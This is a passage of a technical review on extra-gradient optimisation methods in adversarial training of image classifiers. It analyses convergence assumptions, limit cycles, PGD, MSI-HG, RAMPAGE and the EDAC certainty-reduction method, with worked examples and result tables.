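(This is Ya-Ping Hsieh, not Yu-Guan Hsieh, who led the work on separate step sizes for noisy gradients.) The origin is still the only stationary point. The new term pushes y outwards when y is small and inwards when y is large. Averaged around a circle of radius r, the push is proportional to r²/2 − 3r⁴/8, which is zero at r² = 4/3. The players therefore settle into a limit cycle, an orbit about 1.15 from the origin, and no point on it is stationary.

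Extra-gradient's pull towards the origin should counteract this outward push, but the pull scales with η² while the push scales with εη. If the step size η shrinks over time, as it does in most theorems about noisy gradients, the push eventually exceeds the pull.

Hsieh and colleagues proved a general version of this result. With suitably shrinking steps, gradient descent-ascent, extra-gradient, the optimistic method and the implicit method all eventually follow the same continuous path, given by dz/dt = −F(z). If this equation has an attracting cycle, each method converges to the cycle with high probability when started nearby. In their examples, averaging the points didn't help, because the average settled at a point that wasn't stationary.

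In another of their examples, called Forsaken, a stable solution sits inside a repelling cycle, with an attracting cycle further out. Runs that start outside the repelling cycle never reach the solution. Pethick and colleagues found that EG+ also gets stuck on the outer cycle, because c is too large for a trial step of 1/L. But L describes the fastest change of F anywhere, and F often changes more slowly near the current point. Their method, CurvatureEG+, measures the local rate of change and takes a longer trial step where that rate is below L. It then needs only c < γ/2, and in their tests it escaped the cycle and reached the solution.

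All of these examples have two variables. Hsieh and colleagues describe it as an open question whether such cycles occur in large-scale training.

### Do networks satisfy the assumptions?

The theorems about EG+ and its relatives assume a finite L, which a ReLU network doesn't have. Two points on opposite sides of a ReLU kink can be arbitrarily close and still have quite different gradients, so L is infinite even though training almost never lands exactly on a kink. Smooth activation functions would remove this obstacle.

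The weak Minty condition is harder to satisfy. It fails even for a minimisation problem with two separate minima, such as (x² − 1)², whose minima are at −1 and 1. Suppose z* is 1 and take a point just to the right of −1. Moving along −F leads back to −1 and away from z*. As the point approaches −1, the left side of the condition shrinks in proportion to F, but the allowance on the right shrinks in proportion to F², so no constant c is large enough. Choosing −1 or 0 as z* fails for the same reason.

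The condition generally excludes any second stationary point, apart from degenerate ones. Neural networks have many, because swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so every solution has copies elsewhere among the possible weights. The condition is therefore likely to hold, at best, in a region around a single solution. That could be enough, since Diakonikolas and colleagues need it only within twice the starting distance from z*, but nobody has shown that any practical network meets it even in that region.

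Extra-gradient training may still work, just as gradient descent can minimise (x² − 1)² even though that function violates the condition. But the guarantee doesn't apply, so the case for using these methods on neural networks has to rest on experiments.

### PGD training is close to minimisation

Adversarial training may also lack the problem that extra-gradient methods were designed to solve. In the xy game, descent-ascent fails because both players take small steps and each reacts too late to the other. PGD adversarial training instead runs a whole attack before each weight update.

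Suppose the maximising player in the xy game must keep y between −1 and 1 and always gives the best response. That response is y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative, so the other player is minimising |x|. Starting from x = 1 with steps of 0.3, x goes to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and back to 0.1. From there x stays within one step of the solution, and shrinking the steps brings it to zero. If both players instead take small simultaneous steps within the same limits, they cycle forever.

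A full response helps in the other examples too. In Hsieh and colleagues' modified xy game, x = 0 minimises the worst case, and x would approach it if y always made a full response. The function (x − y)² has no saddle point, but x = 0.5 gives the smallest worst-case value, 0.25. Adversarial training needs only the minimising player's solution, because the trainer keeps the weights and discards the perturbations.

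Hsieh and colleagues' theorems explicitly exclude methods with a best-response attacker. They cover methods that take several steps for one player and then several for the other, but only if both players' step sizes shrink towards zero, and PGD normally keeps its step size fixed.

Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss fell consistently during training, as one would expect from minimisation. They measured the loss with PGD, so the measurement is only as accurate as that attack. An attack with few steps may find a loss well below the true maximum. "Free" training, which carries its perturbations over from one weight update to the next, is closer to a real two-player process.

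If the attack is nearly exact, an extra-gradient step has little rotation to cancel, and the step has no advantage in ordinary convex minimisation. If it still improves robustness when used with a strong attack, the cause would have to be something else, such as taking gradients at shifted weights.

### When the defender also responds fully

A strong attacker doesn't guarantee convergence. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analysed a linear classifier for which the attacker and defender take turns, each finding an exact best response to the other's last move.

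The classifier predicts the sign of w·x for a label y of +1 or −1, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta))\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. Each feature xᵢ has mean yμᵢ and is independent of the others given the label. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε, so the worst perturbation is −yε·sign(w). Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| is at most ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

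Suppose a feature's mean in the positive class is μ = 0.01 and the attacker can shift it by ε = 0.02. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker shifts the mean to −0.01, and the defender's best response is a negative or zero weight. If the new weight is negative, the attacker shifts the mean to 0.03, and the best weight is then positive or zero. Balcan and colleagues proved that a non-robust feature's weight never keeps the same sign two rounds in a row. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough weight penalty, the classifier never converges.

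The game has an equilibrium, and the equilibrium classifier is unique and puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the means of those features exactly to zero, so the defender can learn nothing from them. The worst-case attack shifts the means past zero, which creates a reversed pattern for the defender to fit.

An experiment tested this on artificial data with one robust feature that predicted the correct label 70% of the time and about 2,000 non-robust features. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Putting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimising it directly gave 70% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy.

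How far this applies to PGD training depends on how much the defender changes between attacks. If the defender takes only a small step each time, a positive weight on the feature above moves down until it crosses zero, the attacker reverses direction, and the weight moves back up. The weight stays near zero, which is the robust solution. Balcan and colleagues' experiments with a linear classifier for handwritten zeros and ones agree with this. With one weight step per attack, alternating training and direct minimisation did about equally well. Two steps lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by about 10 points, and three steps lowered it by almost 20. With five steps, its robust accuracy after ten rounds was around 20%, compared with 80% for direct minimisation.

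Standard PGD training updates the model once per attack, so the proof is mainly a warning against letting the defender fit old adversarial examples too well. Balcan and colleagues note that exact best responses may not occur in practice.

### Lower loss and robust accuracy

Even a perfect solution to the training problem might not be the most robust network. The goal is to minimise the error rate, but the error on each example is either 0 or 1, which provides no useful gradient, so training uses cross-entropy instead. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker.

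Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error. The defender can lower the error by pushing the bound down. When the attacker pushes the bound up, however, the error underneath needn't move. Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outputs, shown here for ten classes, with the first class correct:

| Perturbation | Probability of correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
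|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses A and misses the adversarial example, B. Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the margin, the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The margin is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, so it is higher for B than for A. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the two players have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

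The BETA attack maximises the margin separately for each wrong class and keeps the best result, so it runs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10. On the best checkpoint of a PGD-trained network, accuracy was 45.91% under a 40-step PGD attack and 43.64% under 10 steps of BETA. The mismatch is therefore real but affects only a few percent of images.

Robey and colleagues also trained networks with BETA. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, trained with ten attack steps. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

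| Training method | Clean, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART | 78.80% | 48.41% | 41.55% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |

BETA's best checkpoint is no more robust than PGD's, but its last checkpoint is almost as robust as its best. Robey and colleagues conclude that the mismatched objective causes robust overfitting. The benefit looks larger under the 40-step attack, where PGD training loses 6.5 points by the end, than under APGD, where it loses only 1.7. Oddly, PGD's last checkpoint scores higher under APGD, which is usually the stronger attack.

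*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) explains robust overfitting differently, attributing it to the defender memorising non-robust features after the learning rate drops. This resembles the failure in Balcan and colleagues' linear game, although the 2023 paper criticises earlier game-theoretic work for studying only toy models.

Convergence on the training data isn't enough to make a network robust on new data. The theorems about extra-gradient methods bound the gradient or the gap of the training objective, but in robust overfitting, robustness on test data gets worse while the training objective is still improving. A method that solves the training problem more efficiently might start to overfit sooner.

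## Extra-gradient updates on the weights and the perturbations

In adversarial training, one player controls the network's weights θ and the other controls a perturbation δ for each training image. Applying the extra-gradient method to both players gives the following algorithm, with step size η for the weights and α for the perturbations.

```
for each batch of images:
    δ     ← stored perturbations of these images
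    g, h  ← loss gradients for θ and δ, computed at (θ, δ)
    θ_try ← θ − η·g                          (trial step)
    δ_try ← clip(δ + α·h, −ε, ε)
    g, h  ← loss gradients for θ and δ, computed at (θ_try, δ_try)
    θ     ← θ − η·g                          (update from the original point)
    δ     ← clip(δ + α·h, −ε, ε)
    store δ
```

Each forward-backward pass yields the gradients for both the weights and the perturbations, so an extra-gradient iteration takes 2 passes, one to extrapolate and one to update. PGD training with a 10-step attack takes 11. But the extra-gradient method also moves each perturbation only one step per iteration.

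"Free" training is the closest method in common use. It updates the weights and the perturbations simultaneously, with no trial step, and starts each new batch from the previous batch's perturbations, which belong to other images. Simultaneous updates spiral outwards in the xy game, but on CIFAR-10 they worked about as well as PGD training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* reports 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack when training repeats each batch eight times, and 45.8% for training with 7-step PGD. Free training took 785 minutes and PGD training took 5,418. If the weights and perturbations cycle in free training, the cycling does little visible harm, so a trial step would have little to correct.

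### Restarted attacks

PGD training doesn't fit this pseudocode, because it restarts every attack and stores no perturbations. The final update of δ then has no effect. What remains is a trial step for the weights alone, with a new attack at the look-ahead point:

```
for each batch of images:
    δ     ← 10-step attack on θ              (10 passes)
    g     ← loss gradient for θ at (θ, δ)    (1 pass)
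    θ_try ← θ − η·g
    δ_try ← 10-step attack on θ_try          (10 passes)
    g     ← loss gradient for θ at (θ_try, δ_try)   (1 pass)
    θ     ← θ − η·g
```

The second attack doubles the computation to 22 passes. If both attacks find the worst perturbation exactly, the procedure is extra-gradient minimisation of the worst-case loss, and a simple example shows why this is inefficient. Suppose the worst-case loss is the quadratic hθ²/2 for a single weight θ. With step size η, a plain gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, while an extra-gradient step multiplies it by 1 − ηh + (ηh)². For ηh = 0.5 the factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the extra-gradient step makes half the progress for twice the computation.

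Reusing the first attack's perturbations at the look-ahead point would avoid ten passes, but they were computed for the old weights. The optimistic form doesn't need a second attack because it takes its trial step with an old gradient.

| Version | Passes per weight update |
|---|---|
| PGD training | 11 |
| Both players take one step, with stored perturbations | 2 |
| Look-ahead weights, reusing the first attack | 12 |
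| Look-ahead weights, with a second attack | 22 |
| Optimistic weight update, one attack | 11 |

Storing the perturbations is feasible on small datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so the perturbations take about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A bigger difficulty is that the stored perturbations become outdated. With batches of 100 images, 500 weight updates pass before training returns to the same image, whereas the textbook method updates both the weights and the perturbations at every iteration.

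Stored perturbations can also help without an extra-gradient step. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) starts a one-step attack from each image's perturbation from the previous epoch, and *MemLoss* (2025) adds old adversarial examples to the training data. If a method combines stored perturbations with an extra-gradient step, any improvement could therefore come from the stored perturbations alone.

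### Signed gradients

Mądry and colleagues chose signed steps for PGD because they make the step size easier to set. For extra-gradient methods, though, taking the sign of the gradient undermines the convergence proof even on the xy game.

At the point (0.5, 1), y's gradient is 0.5 and x's gradient is 1. A step using the true gradients is at right angles to the line towards the solution, which is the worst case a convex-concave problem allows. Replacing 0.5 with its sign, 1, makes y move twice as far, and the combined direction then points away from the solution. The sign also jumps from −1 to 1 when a gradient passes through zero, so no finite constant L can bound how fast the signed gradient changes.

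Adversarial training can work without taking the sign of the gradient. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten unsigned steps. The network kept 52.2% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack, 3.9 points more than with signed steps. This attack is a fairly weak test of robustness, but the result suggests that someone who wants to stay closer to the theory could drop the sign.

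### The same batch or two different ones

*Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) argues for using the same batch in the trial step and the update, because the resulting step approximates the implicit step for that batch's loss. A step that uses two different batches usually doesn't approximate any implicit step.

Neither using the same batch for both steps nor drawing independent batches is always better, as Yoon and Loizou (2026) show in *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities*. They construct problems with two equally likely batches whose average is the xy game. If one batch adds a pull of strength 0.8 towards the solution and the other adds an equal push away from it, then for a small step size η, using the same batch twice multiplies the expected squared distance to the solution by about 1 + 0.92η², so the players diverge.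 With independent batches, the factor is about 1 − 0.36η². The same-batch version fails because the pull is evaluated at a look-ahead point closer to the solution, where it is weaker, and the push at one further away, where it is stronger.

Now suppose neither batch pulls or pushes the players, but one rotates them at 2.5 times the average speed and the other rotates them backwards at half the average speed. Using the same batch twice gives a factor of about 1 − 3.25η², and using independent batches gives about 1 + 1.25η², so this time only the same-batch version converges.

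Yoon and Loizou also found a problem on which the same-batch version diverges even with a long trial step and a shorter update, although those step sizes work when the noise is independent.

In adversarial training, it is natural for the joint algorithm to use the same batch for the look-ahead step and the update. Each perturbation belongs to a particular image, so an update on other images would not use the look-ahead perturbations.

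### The semi-implicit hybrid gradient method

The most direct attempt to bring this kind of method to image classifiers came from Kim and Seo (2022), in *Semi-Implicit Hybrid Gradient Methods with Application to Adversarial Robustness*. Their method, SI-HG, keeps the perturbations between updates and treats the two players differently. Write J(θ, δ) for the average training loss. In the simplest version, one iteration is

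$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\big[2\nabla_\theta J(\theta_k,\delta_k)-\nabla_\theta J(\theta_{k-1},\delta_{k-1})\big]$$
$$\delta_{k+1}=P\big(\delta_k+\tau\nabla_\delta J(\theta_{k+1},\delta_{k+1})\big)$$

The semi-implicit method updates the weights using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, as in the optimistic method. It updates the perturbations with an implicit step of size τ, so δ_{k+1} appears on both sides of the equation.

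In the xy game, y's gradient is just x, so the implicit step needs no equation solving. Without the weight correction, the players would take alternating gradient steps, which never approach the solution. With the correction and both step sizes at 0.5, they go from (1, 0) to a distance of 0.29 from the solution in ten iterations, compared with 0.35 for extra-gradient and 0.24 for the optimistic method.

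For a neural network, Kim and Seo rewrite the implicit step as an attack with a penalty for moving away from the stored perturbation:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big\{J(\theta_{k+1},\delta)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\|\delta-\delta_k\|^2\Big\}$$

The penalty makes the attack tractable. The loss can curve upwards in δ by at most L, and the penalty curves downwards by 1/τ. The theorem requires τ to be at most 1/(6L), so the downward curvature always outweighs the upward curvature and the penalised loss has a single peak, whereas an ordinary attack has to search among many. The drawback is that a perturbation can move only a short way at each update.

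### What the convergence theorem covers

Kim and Seo proved that, over K iterations, the average squared gradient norm is at most a constant divided by K. Their theorem assumes a finite L and the weak Minty condition, which limits how far the gradients may point away from a solution. In their simplified form for the version above, both step sizes must be at most 1/(6L). At those step sizes, the constant c in the weak Minty condition must be below 1/(96L), one twelfth of the original limit for EG+. They also proved geometric convergence under a stronger condition.

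They compare their O(1/K) rate with the O(1/√K) of two earlier adversarial training methods. Dynamic Adversarial Training (DAT) adjusts the number of attack steps during training, and You Only Propagate Once (YOPO) uses the layered structure of the network to reduce the computation attack steps need. All three rates are for the squared gradient norm, so 1/K becomes 1/√K for the norm, which is the same order as EG+ and slower than the 1/k of Lee and Kim's fast extra-gradient method.

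The comparison also mixes different settings. The results for DAT and YOPO allow minibatch gradients for both players, and they bound the gradient only up to an additive constant. Kim and Seo's stochastic version updates one batch's perturbations at a time but needs the exact weight gradient over the whole training set. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 100, each weight update would require a pass through all 500 batches. Part of the faster rate therefore comes from assuming that the weight gradients have no noise.

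Kim and Seo acknowledge that the assumption of a finite L is generally false in deep learning, but speculate that it may hold approximately or locally.

### The minibatch version

For their experiments, Kim and Seo used a minibatch version, MSI-HG, which the theorem doesn't cover. They conjecture that it also converges faster than 1/√K, but leave the proof to future work. For each batch, the algorithm does the following.

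```
for each batch i, in random order:
    δ_i   ← T-step attack on θ, starting near the stored δ_i
    g_new ← loss gradient for θ on batch i, at (θ, δ_i)
    θ     ← θ − η·(2·g_new − g_old)
    g_old ← g_new
    store δ_i
```

With T = 10, this takes 11 passes, the same as PGD training. But both halves of the method differ from the version in the theorem.

Kim and Seo dropped the quadratic penalty from the attack because they wanted to keep signed steps, which they thought might not work with it. Instead, they confined each entry of the perturbation to within τ of its stored value. On CIFAR-10 they used τ = 14/255 with ε = 8/255, so an entry stored at +8/255 can move anywhere between −6/255 and +8/255, and an entry stored between −6/255 and +6/255 can take any allowed value. The restriction therefore barely limits the attack, and the loss has multiple peaks again.

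The starting point retains some memory because it is random but centred on the stored perturbation. An entry stored at +8/255 starts with a positive value about 79% of the time, compared with 50% in PGD training. Kim and Seo say they used the smallest τ and T that gave convergence without harming robustness. Both values were near or at the top of the range they considered (τ below 16/255 and T at most 10). This suggests that a stronger memory or an attack that took less compute would have made the CIFAR-10 results worse.

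In the weight update, g_old comes from a different batch, so the difference between the two gradients also contains random variation between batches. If that variation is independent from batch to batch, its variance in a single update is five times that of a plain gradient step (2² + 1²). The next update cancels most of the excess because it subtracts the gradient that the current update doubled.

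Kim and Seo also passed this combination to stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, an optimiser that sums past gradients, shrinking their contribution by 10% at each step. The table shows the resulting weight of each gradient in the current update. Nesterov momentum is a standard variant, shown here as deep-learning software usually implements it.

| Optimiser | Current gradient | One step old | Two steps old | Three steps old |
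|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary momentum | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Nesterov momentum | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| MSI-HG with momentum | 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

MSI-HG's weight update is almost the same as Nesterov momentum, which is commonly used for ordinary minimisation. Gidel and colleagues point out that Nesterov's method does not converge on the xy game. So if MSI-HG outperforms PGD training, it need not be because it handles the min-max structure better.

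### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Kim and Seo compared MSI-HG with PGD training, DAT and YOPO on three datasets, averaging results over five runs. The CIFAR-10 models were mid-sized residual networks (PreActResNet-18), trained for 30 epochs with ε = 8/255. The SVHN models were smaller and trained for 15 epochs with ε = 4/255. The table gives accuracies at the end of training. PGD-50-10 is an attack with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

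| Dataset | Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 76.19% | 46.35% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT | 67.93% | 34.72% | 34.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | YOPO | 83.99% | 44.72% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | MSI-HG | 82.04% | 48.91% | 48.27% |
| SVHN | PGD | 91.31% | 66.94% | 66.40% |
| SVHN | DAT | 91.23% | 61.68% | 61.04% |
| SVHN | YOPO | 89.87% | 46.35% | 44.71% |
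| SVHN | MSI-HG | 92.52% | 68.44% | 67.86% |

On CIFAR-10, MSI-HG beat PGD training by 2.4 points under the stronger attack and by 5.9 points on clean images. These are real differences between the two training runs as configured, since the standard deviations across the five runs were below half a point. The SVHN lead under the stronger attack was 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8 among the PGD runs. (On the third dataset, MNIST, the lead almost vanished under the stronger attack.)

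Robust overfitting doesn't explain the gains, because MSI-HG also outperformed PGD training at the best checkpoints. Under PGD-20, MSI-HG reached 49.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.73% for PGD training, and 68.44% on SVHN, compared with 67.21%.

But the PGD baseline on CIFAR-10 was weak. Robey and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 83.7% clean accuracy at its best checkpoint, over seven points above Kim and Seo's. Rice and colleagues reached 53.3% robust accuracy with plain PGD training on a small residual network, though with a different attack and much longer training. DAT's 34.7% also suggests that the training schedule didn't suit every baseline. Kim and Seo found that YOPO didn't converge under this type of schedule, so they took its CIFAR-10 figures from the original YOPO paper, which used a slightly different attack.

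The experiment does support faster training on a short schedule. MSI-HG was more accurate after 15 epochs than PGD training was after 30, on both clean and attacked images. Faster early progress would produce this result even if both methods ended up equally robust after longer training. Kim and Seo attribute the speed to remembering the perturbations, which they say makes the momentum-like weight update possible. But in MSI-HG that update needs only the previous batch's gradient, so it would also work with restarted attacks. They report no experiment that tests the memory and the weight update separately, and no comparison with Nesterov momentum.

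### RAMPAGE and other small tests

More recent work on extra-gradient methods has used adversarial training mainly as a small test problem for optimisers. One example is RAMPAGE, the method with random look-ahead points that Luo and colleagues published in March 2026. In the improved version, RAMPAGE+, each iteration draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

$$a=z-2\eta u F(z),\qquad b=z-2\eta(1-u)F(z)$$
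$$z'=z-\frac{\eta}{2}\big[F(a)+F(b)\big]$$

Setting u = 1/2 makes both look-ahead points the same and gives back the extra-gradient method.

Luo and colleagues tested RAMPAGE+ on adversarial logistic regression with the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, which has 569 samples and 30 features. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, equivalent to a network with no hidden layers. A penalty on the attacker, proportional to the squared length of each perturbation, replaces the hard limit ε.

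The extra-gradient method converged with a step size of 1.41 but not with 1.42. RAMPAGE+ still converged at 2.23, a step 58% longer, but it computes three gradients per iteration instead of two. If progress is proportional to step size, RAMPAGE+ gains only about 5% per gradient. The 100 repeated trials add little information about extra-gradient, because every trial started from the same point and the method is deterministic here.

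The experiment can show whether an optimiser stays stable on a smooth problem with exact gradients. It gives little evidence about robust networks, because Luo and colleagues measured the size of the remaining gradient, not accuracy on clean or attacked data. The attacker's problem is also unusually easy. A linear classifier's loss depends on a perturbation only through its component along the weight vector, so the attacker can find the worst perturbation by searching over a single number, which isn't possible with a deep network.

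*A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (September 2026) reports a similarly limited test. It trains a small network on 20 MNIST images, and the adversary can choose from ten fixed alternatives to each image. The paper's min-max method, which is not an extra-gradient method, needed 11.4% fewer gradient computations than the most efficient competing method. The paper states that the experiment doesn't measure test accuracy or robustness to unrestricted perturbations.

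Kim and Seo's work is the only substantial direct application of the extra-gradient method to image classifiers. The nearest other use is training a language model. *Distributed Methods with Compressed Communication for Solving Variational Inequalities, with Theoretical Guarantees* (2021) develops relatives of the method for groups of computers with slow connections. In one experiment, 16 machines trained the language model ALBERT on perturbed inputs, using a standard optimiser with its momentum reversed to imitate the new method. The experiment compared ways of compressing gradients and measured only training loss and scores on language tasks, so it provides no evidence about robustness.

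*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines gradients from clean images, adversarial images and perturbed weights, and despite its name is not an extra-gradient method. EDAC does build on the extra-gradient idea, but its trial step changes only the weights and is meant to make the model less certain about adversarial examples.

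## The EDAC method, which adds a step to reduce model certainty

EDAC is a form of adversarial training that changes the weights twice in each iteration. The first change makes the network less certain about adversarial examples, and the second is the usual step to lower the adversarial loss. Zhang and colleagues presented it in a 2023 preprint as an application of extra-gradient steps. When Zhang and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, they renamed the method DAC, for "decrease adversarial certainty". (This is Minxing Zhang, not Hongyang Zhang, who led the work on TRADES.)

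### Overconfident late checkpoints

The method came from an observation about robust overfitting. Zhang and colleagues took the best and last checkpoints from PGD training on CIFAR-10 and attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD. For each true class, they counted how often the network predicted each of the ten classes. The last checkpoint classified most of the images correctly, while the best checkpoint spread its predictions across more classes. Its predictions on attacked training images also looked more like its predictions on attacked test images.

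Zhang and colleagues call the last checkpoint overconfident. They suggest that a network trained only on adversarial examples it classifies with high certainty will do badly at test time on those it classifies less certainly.

The counts are weak evidence for this because they record only the predicted class. Measuring the network's confidence requires the logits. A network that puts most attacked training images in the correct class has high robust accuracy on the training set. In robust overfitting, that accuracy keeps rising while test robustness falls, so the counts partly measure the overfitting itself.

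Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) proved in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that no finite logits minimise the cross-entropy loss of standard adversarial training. The loss approaches zero only as the gap between the correct logit and every other logit goes to infinity. For example, if the first class is correct, doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.02, without changing the prediction. Once the network classifies an adversarial example correctly, training can therefore keep lowering the loss just by scaling up the logits.

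Melis and colleagues remove this incentive by training the network to match the output probabilities of another robust network. The gap between two logits that minimizes the loss is then finite. If the other network gives two classes probabilities of 0.67 and 0.24, the best gap is ln(0.67/0.24), or about 1.

Rising certainty may still be a side effect of robust overfitting rather than its cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead looks for the cause in the features that the network learns for each class. It also finds that the decline is milder at ε = 2/255 than at larger limits.

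Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, study the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. On their account, cutting the learning rate reduces how much the weights randomly fluctuate in the steepest directions, so robust accuracy jumps. The curvature then keeps growing, and eventually even the smaller fluctuations do more harm. Xiao Zhang also worked on DAC, yet Xu and Zhang write that "a satisfying mechanistic interpretation of the phenomenon is lacking".

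### Definition of adversarial certainty

Adversarial certainty is the variance of the logits on an adversarial example, averaged over the images:

$$\mathrm{AC}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}\big(u^{(i)}\big),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(u)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}(u_k-\bar u)^2$$

Here u⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of logits for the attacked version of image i, m is the number of classes, and ū is the mean of the logits. The attack targets the same network whose certainty is being measured.

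For logits 2, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the variance to about 2.67 and the probability of the first class from 0.67 to 0.87.

Variance is only a rough measure of confidence. The logits 1.73, 1.73 and 0 also have a variance of about 0.67, even though the network is undecided between two classes. The measure ignores which class is correct, so a confident prediction scores the same whether it is right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues considered alternatives such as entropy but chose the variance of the logits, mainly because it gave the most robust networks.

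Lower certainty doesn't necessarily mean a more robust network. Halving the weights and biases of the last layer halves every logit, which cuts their variance for a given input to a quarter. Yet every input still gets the same prediction, so the true robust accuracy doesn't change. If DAC makes networks more robust, it must do more than shrink the logits.

### One iteration

DAC approximates a more difficult problem. Ideally, the trainer would search a region around the current weights for the point with the lowest certainty, attack the network there, and then minimise the loss on the resulting examples. Zhang and colleagues replace this with two gradient steps:

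$$\theta_{t+1/2}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla \mathrm{AC}(\theta_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_{t+1/2}-\gamma\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta_{t+1/2})$$

L_rob is the average loss on adversarial examples, and η and γ are the two step sizes. With a 10-step attack, the procedure is as follows.

```
for each batch of images:
    δ      ← 10-step attack on θ                  (10 passes)
    g_cert ← certainty gradient for θ at (θ, δ)    (1 pass)
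    θ_half ← θ − η·g_cert
    δ_half ← 10-step attack on θ_half             (10 passes)
    g_loss ← loss gradient for θ at (θ_half, δ_half)   (1 pass)
    θ      ← θ_half − γ·g_loss
```

An iteration takes 22 passes, compared with 11 for PGD training. Zhang and colleagues measured 143 seconds per epoch for DAC and 80 for PGD training, so DAC took about 1.8 times as long. At that rate, their standard run of 200 epochs would take about 7.9 hours instead of 4.4.

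EDAC runs a second attack because the first perturbations target the old weights. The certainty step is meant to change the examples that the network trains on, so the trainer has to generate them again after that step.

Under Danskin's theorem, the trainer can treat a perturbation as fixed when differentiating the quantity that the perturbation maximises. This applies to the loss gradient but not to the certainty gradient, because the attack maximises cross-entropy, not certainty. A certainty gradient computed with fixed perturbations therefore misses part of how changing the weights affects certainty.

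### Is EDAC an extra-gradient method?

EDAC first updates the weights to lower the model's certainty, then takes a second step from the updated weights to lower the loss, so the final weights include both steps. This is closer to alternating descent on two losses than to an extra-gradient step, which would compute both gradients from the same loss and apply the second to the original weights.

A small example shows how much the starting point of the second step matters. Suppose there is one weight θ, the loss is ½(θ − 1)², certainty is ½θ², and both step sizes are 0.1. Ordinary training settles at θ = 1. EDAC settles at about 0.53, a compromise between lowering the loss and lowering certainty. If EDAC instead applied the second gradient from the original weight, it would settle at about 1.11, where certainty is higher than after ordinary training. This happens because training stops when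 the look-ahead point reaches 1, where the loss is lowest, and the weight itself is still one certainty step above that point.

Simply adding certainty to the loss as a penalty would give 0.5 in this example, almost the same as EDAC. The similarity is general. If the robust loss is smooth and H is its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, then for small steps

$$\theta_{t+1}\approx\theta_t-\gamma\nabla L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta_t)-\eta\nabla\mathrm{AC}(\theta_t)+\gamma\eta\,H\,\nabla\mathrm{AC}(\theta_t)$$

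The terms with a single step size are exactly a gradient step on L_rob + (η/γ)AC, the loss plus a certainty penalty. Only the last term comes from taking the loss gradient at shifted weights, the step that resembles an extra-gradient method. This term is proportional to the product of the two step sizes, so it has little effect when both are small.

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues justified the first step by citing research in which extra-gradient methods avoid the circling of gradient descent-ascent. They conceded that EDAC is "slightly different from the standard extragradient method" because its extra gradient comes from certainty, but argued that it shares that method's insight.

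This argument has several gaps. Lowering certainty does nothing specific to prevent circling, and PGD training may not circle anyway, because it runs a full attack before each weight update. The preprint also cites a paper by Ya-Ping Hsieh and colleagues that gives examples of extra-gradient methods getting stuck in cycles.

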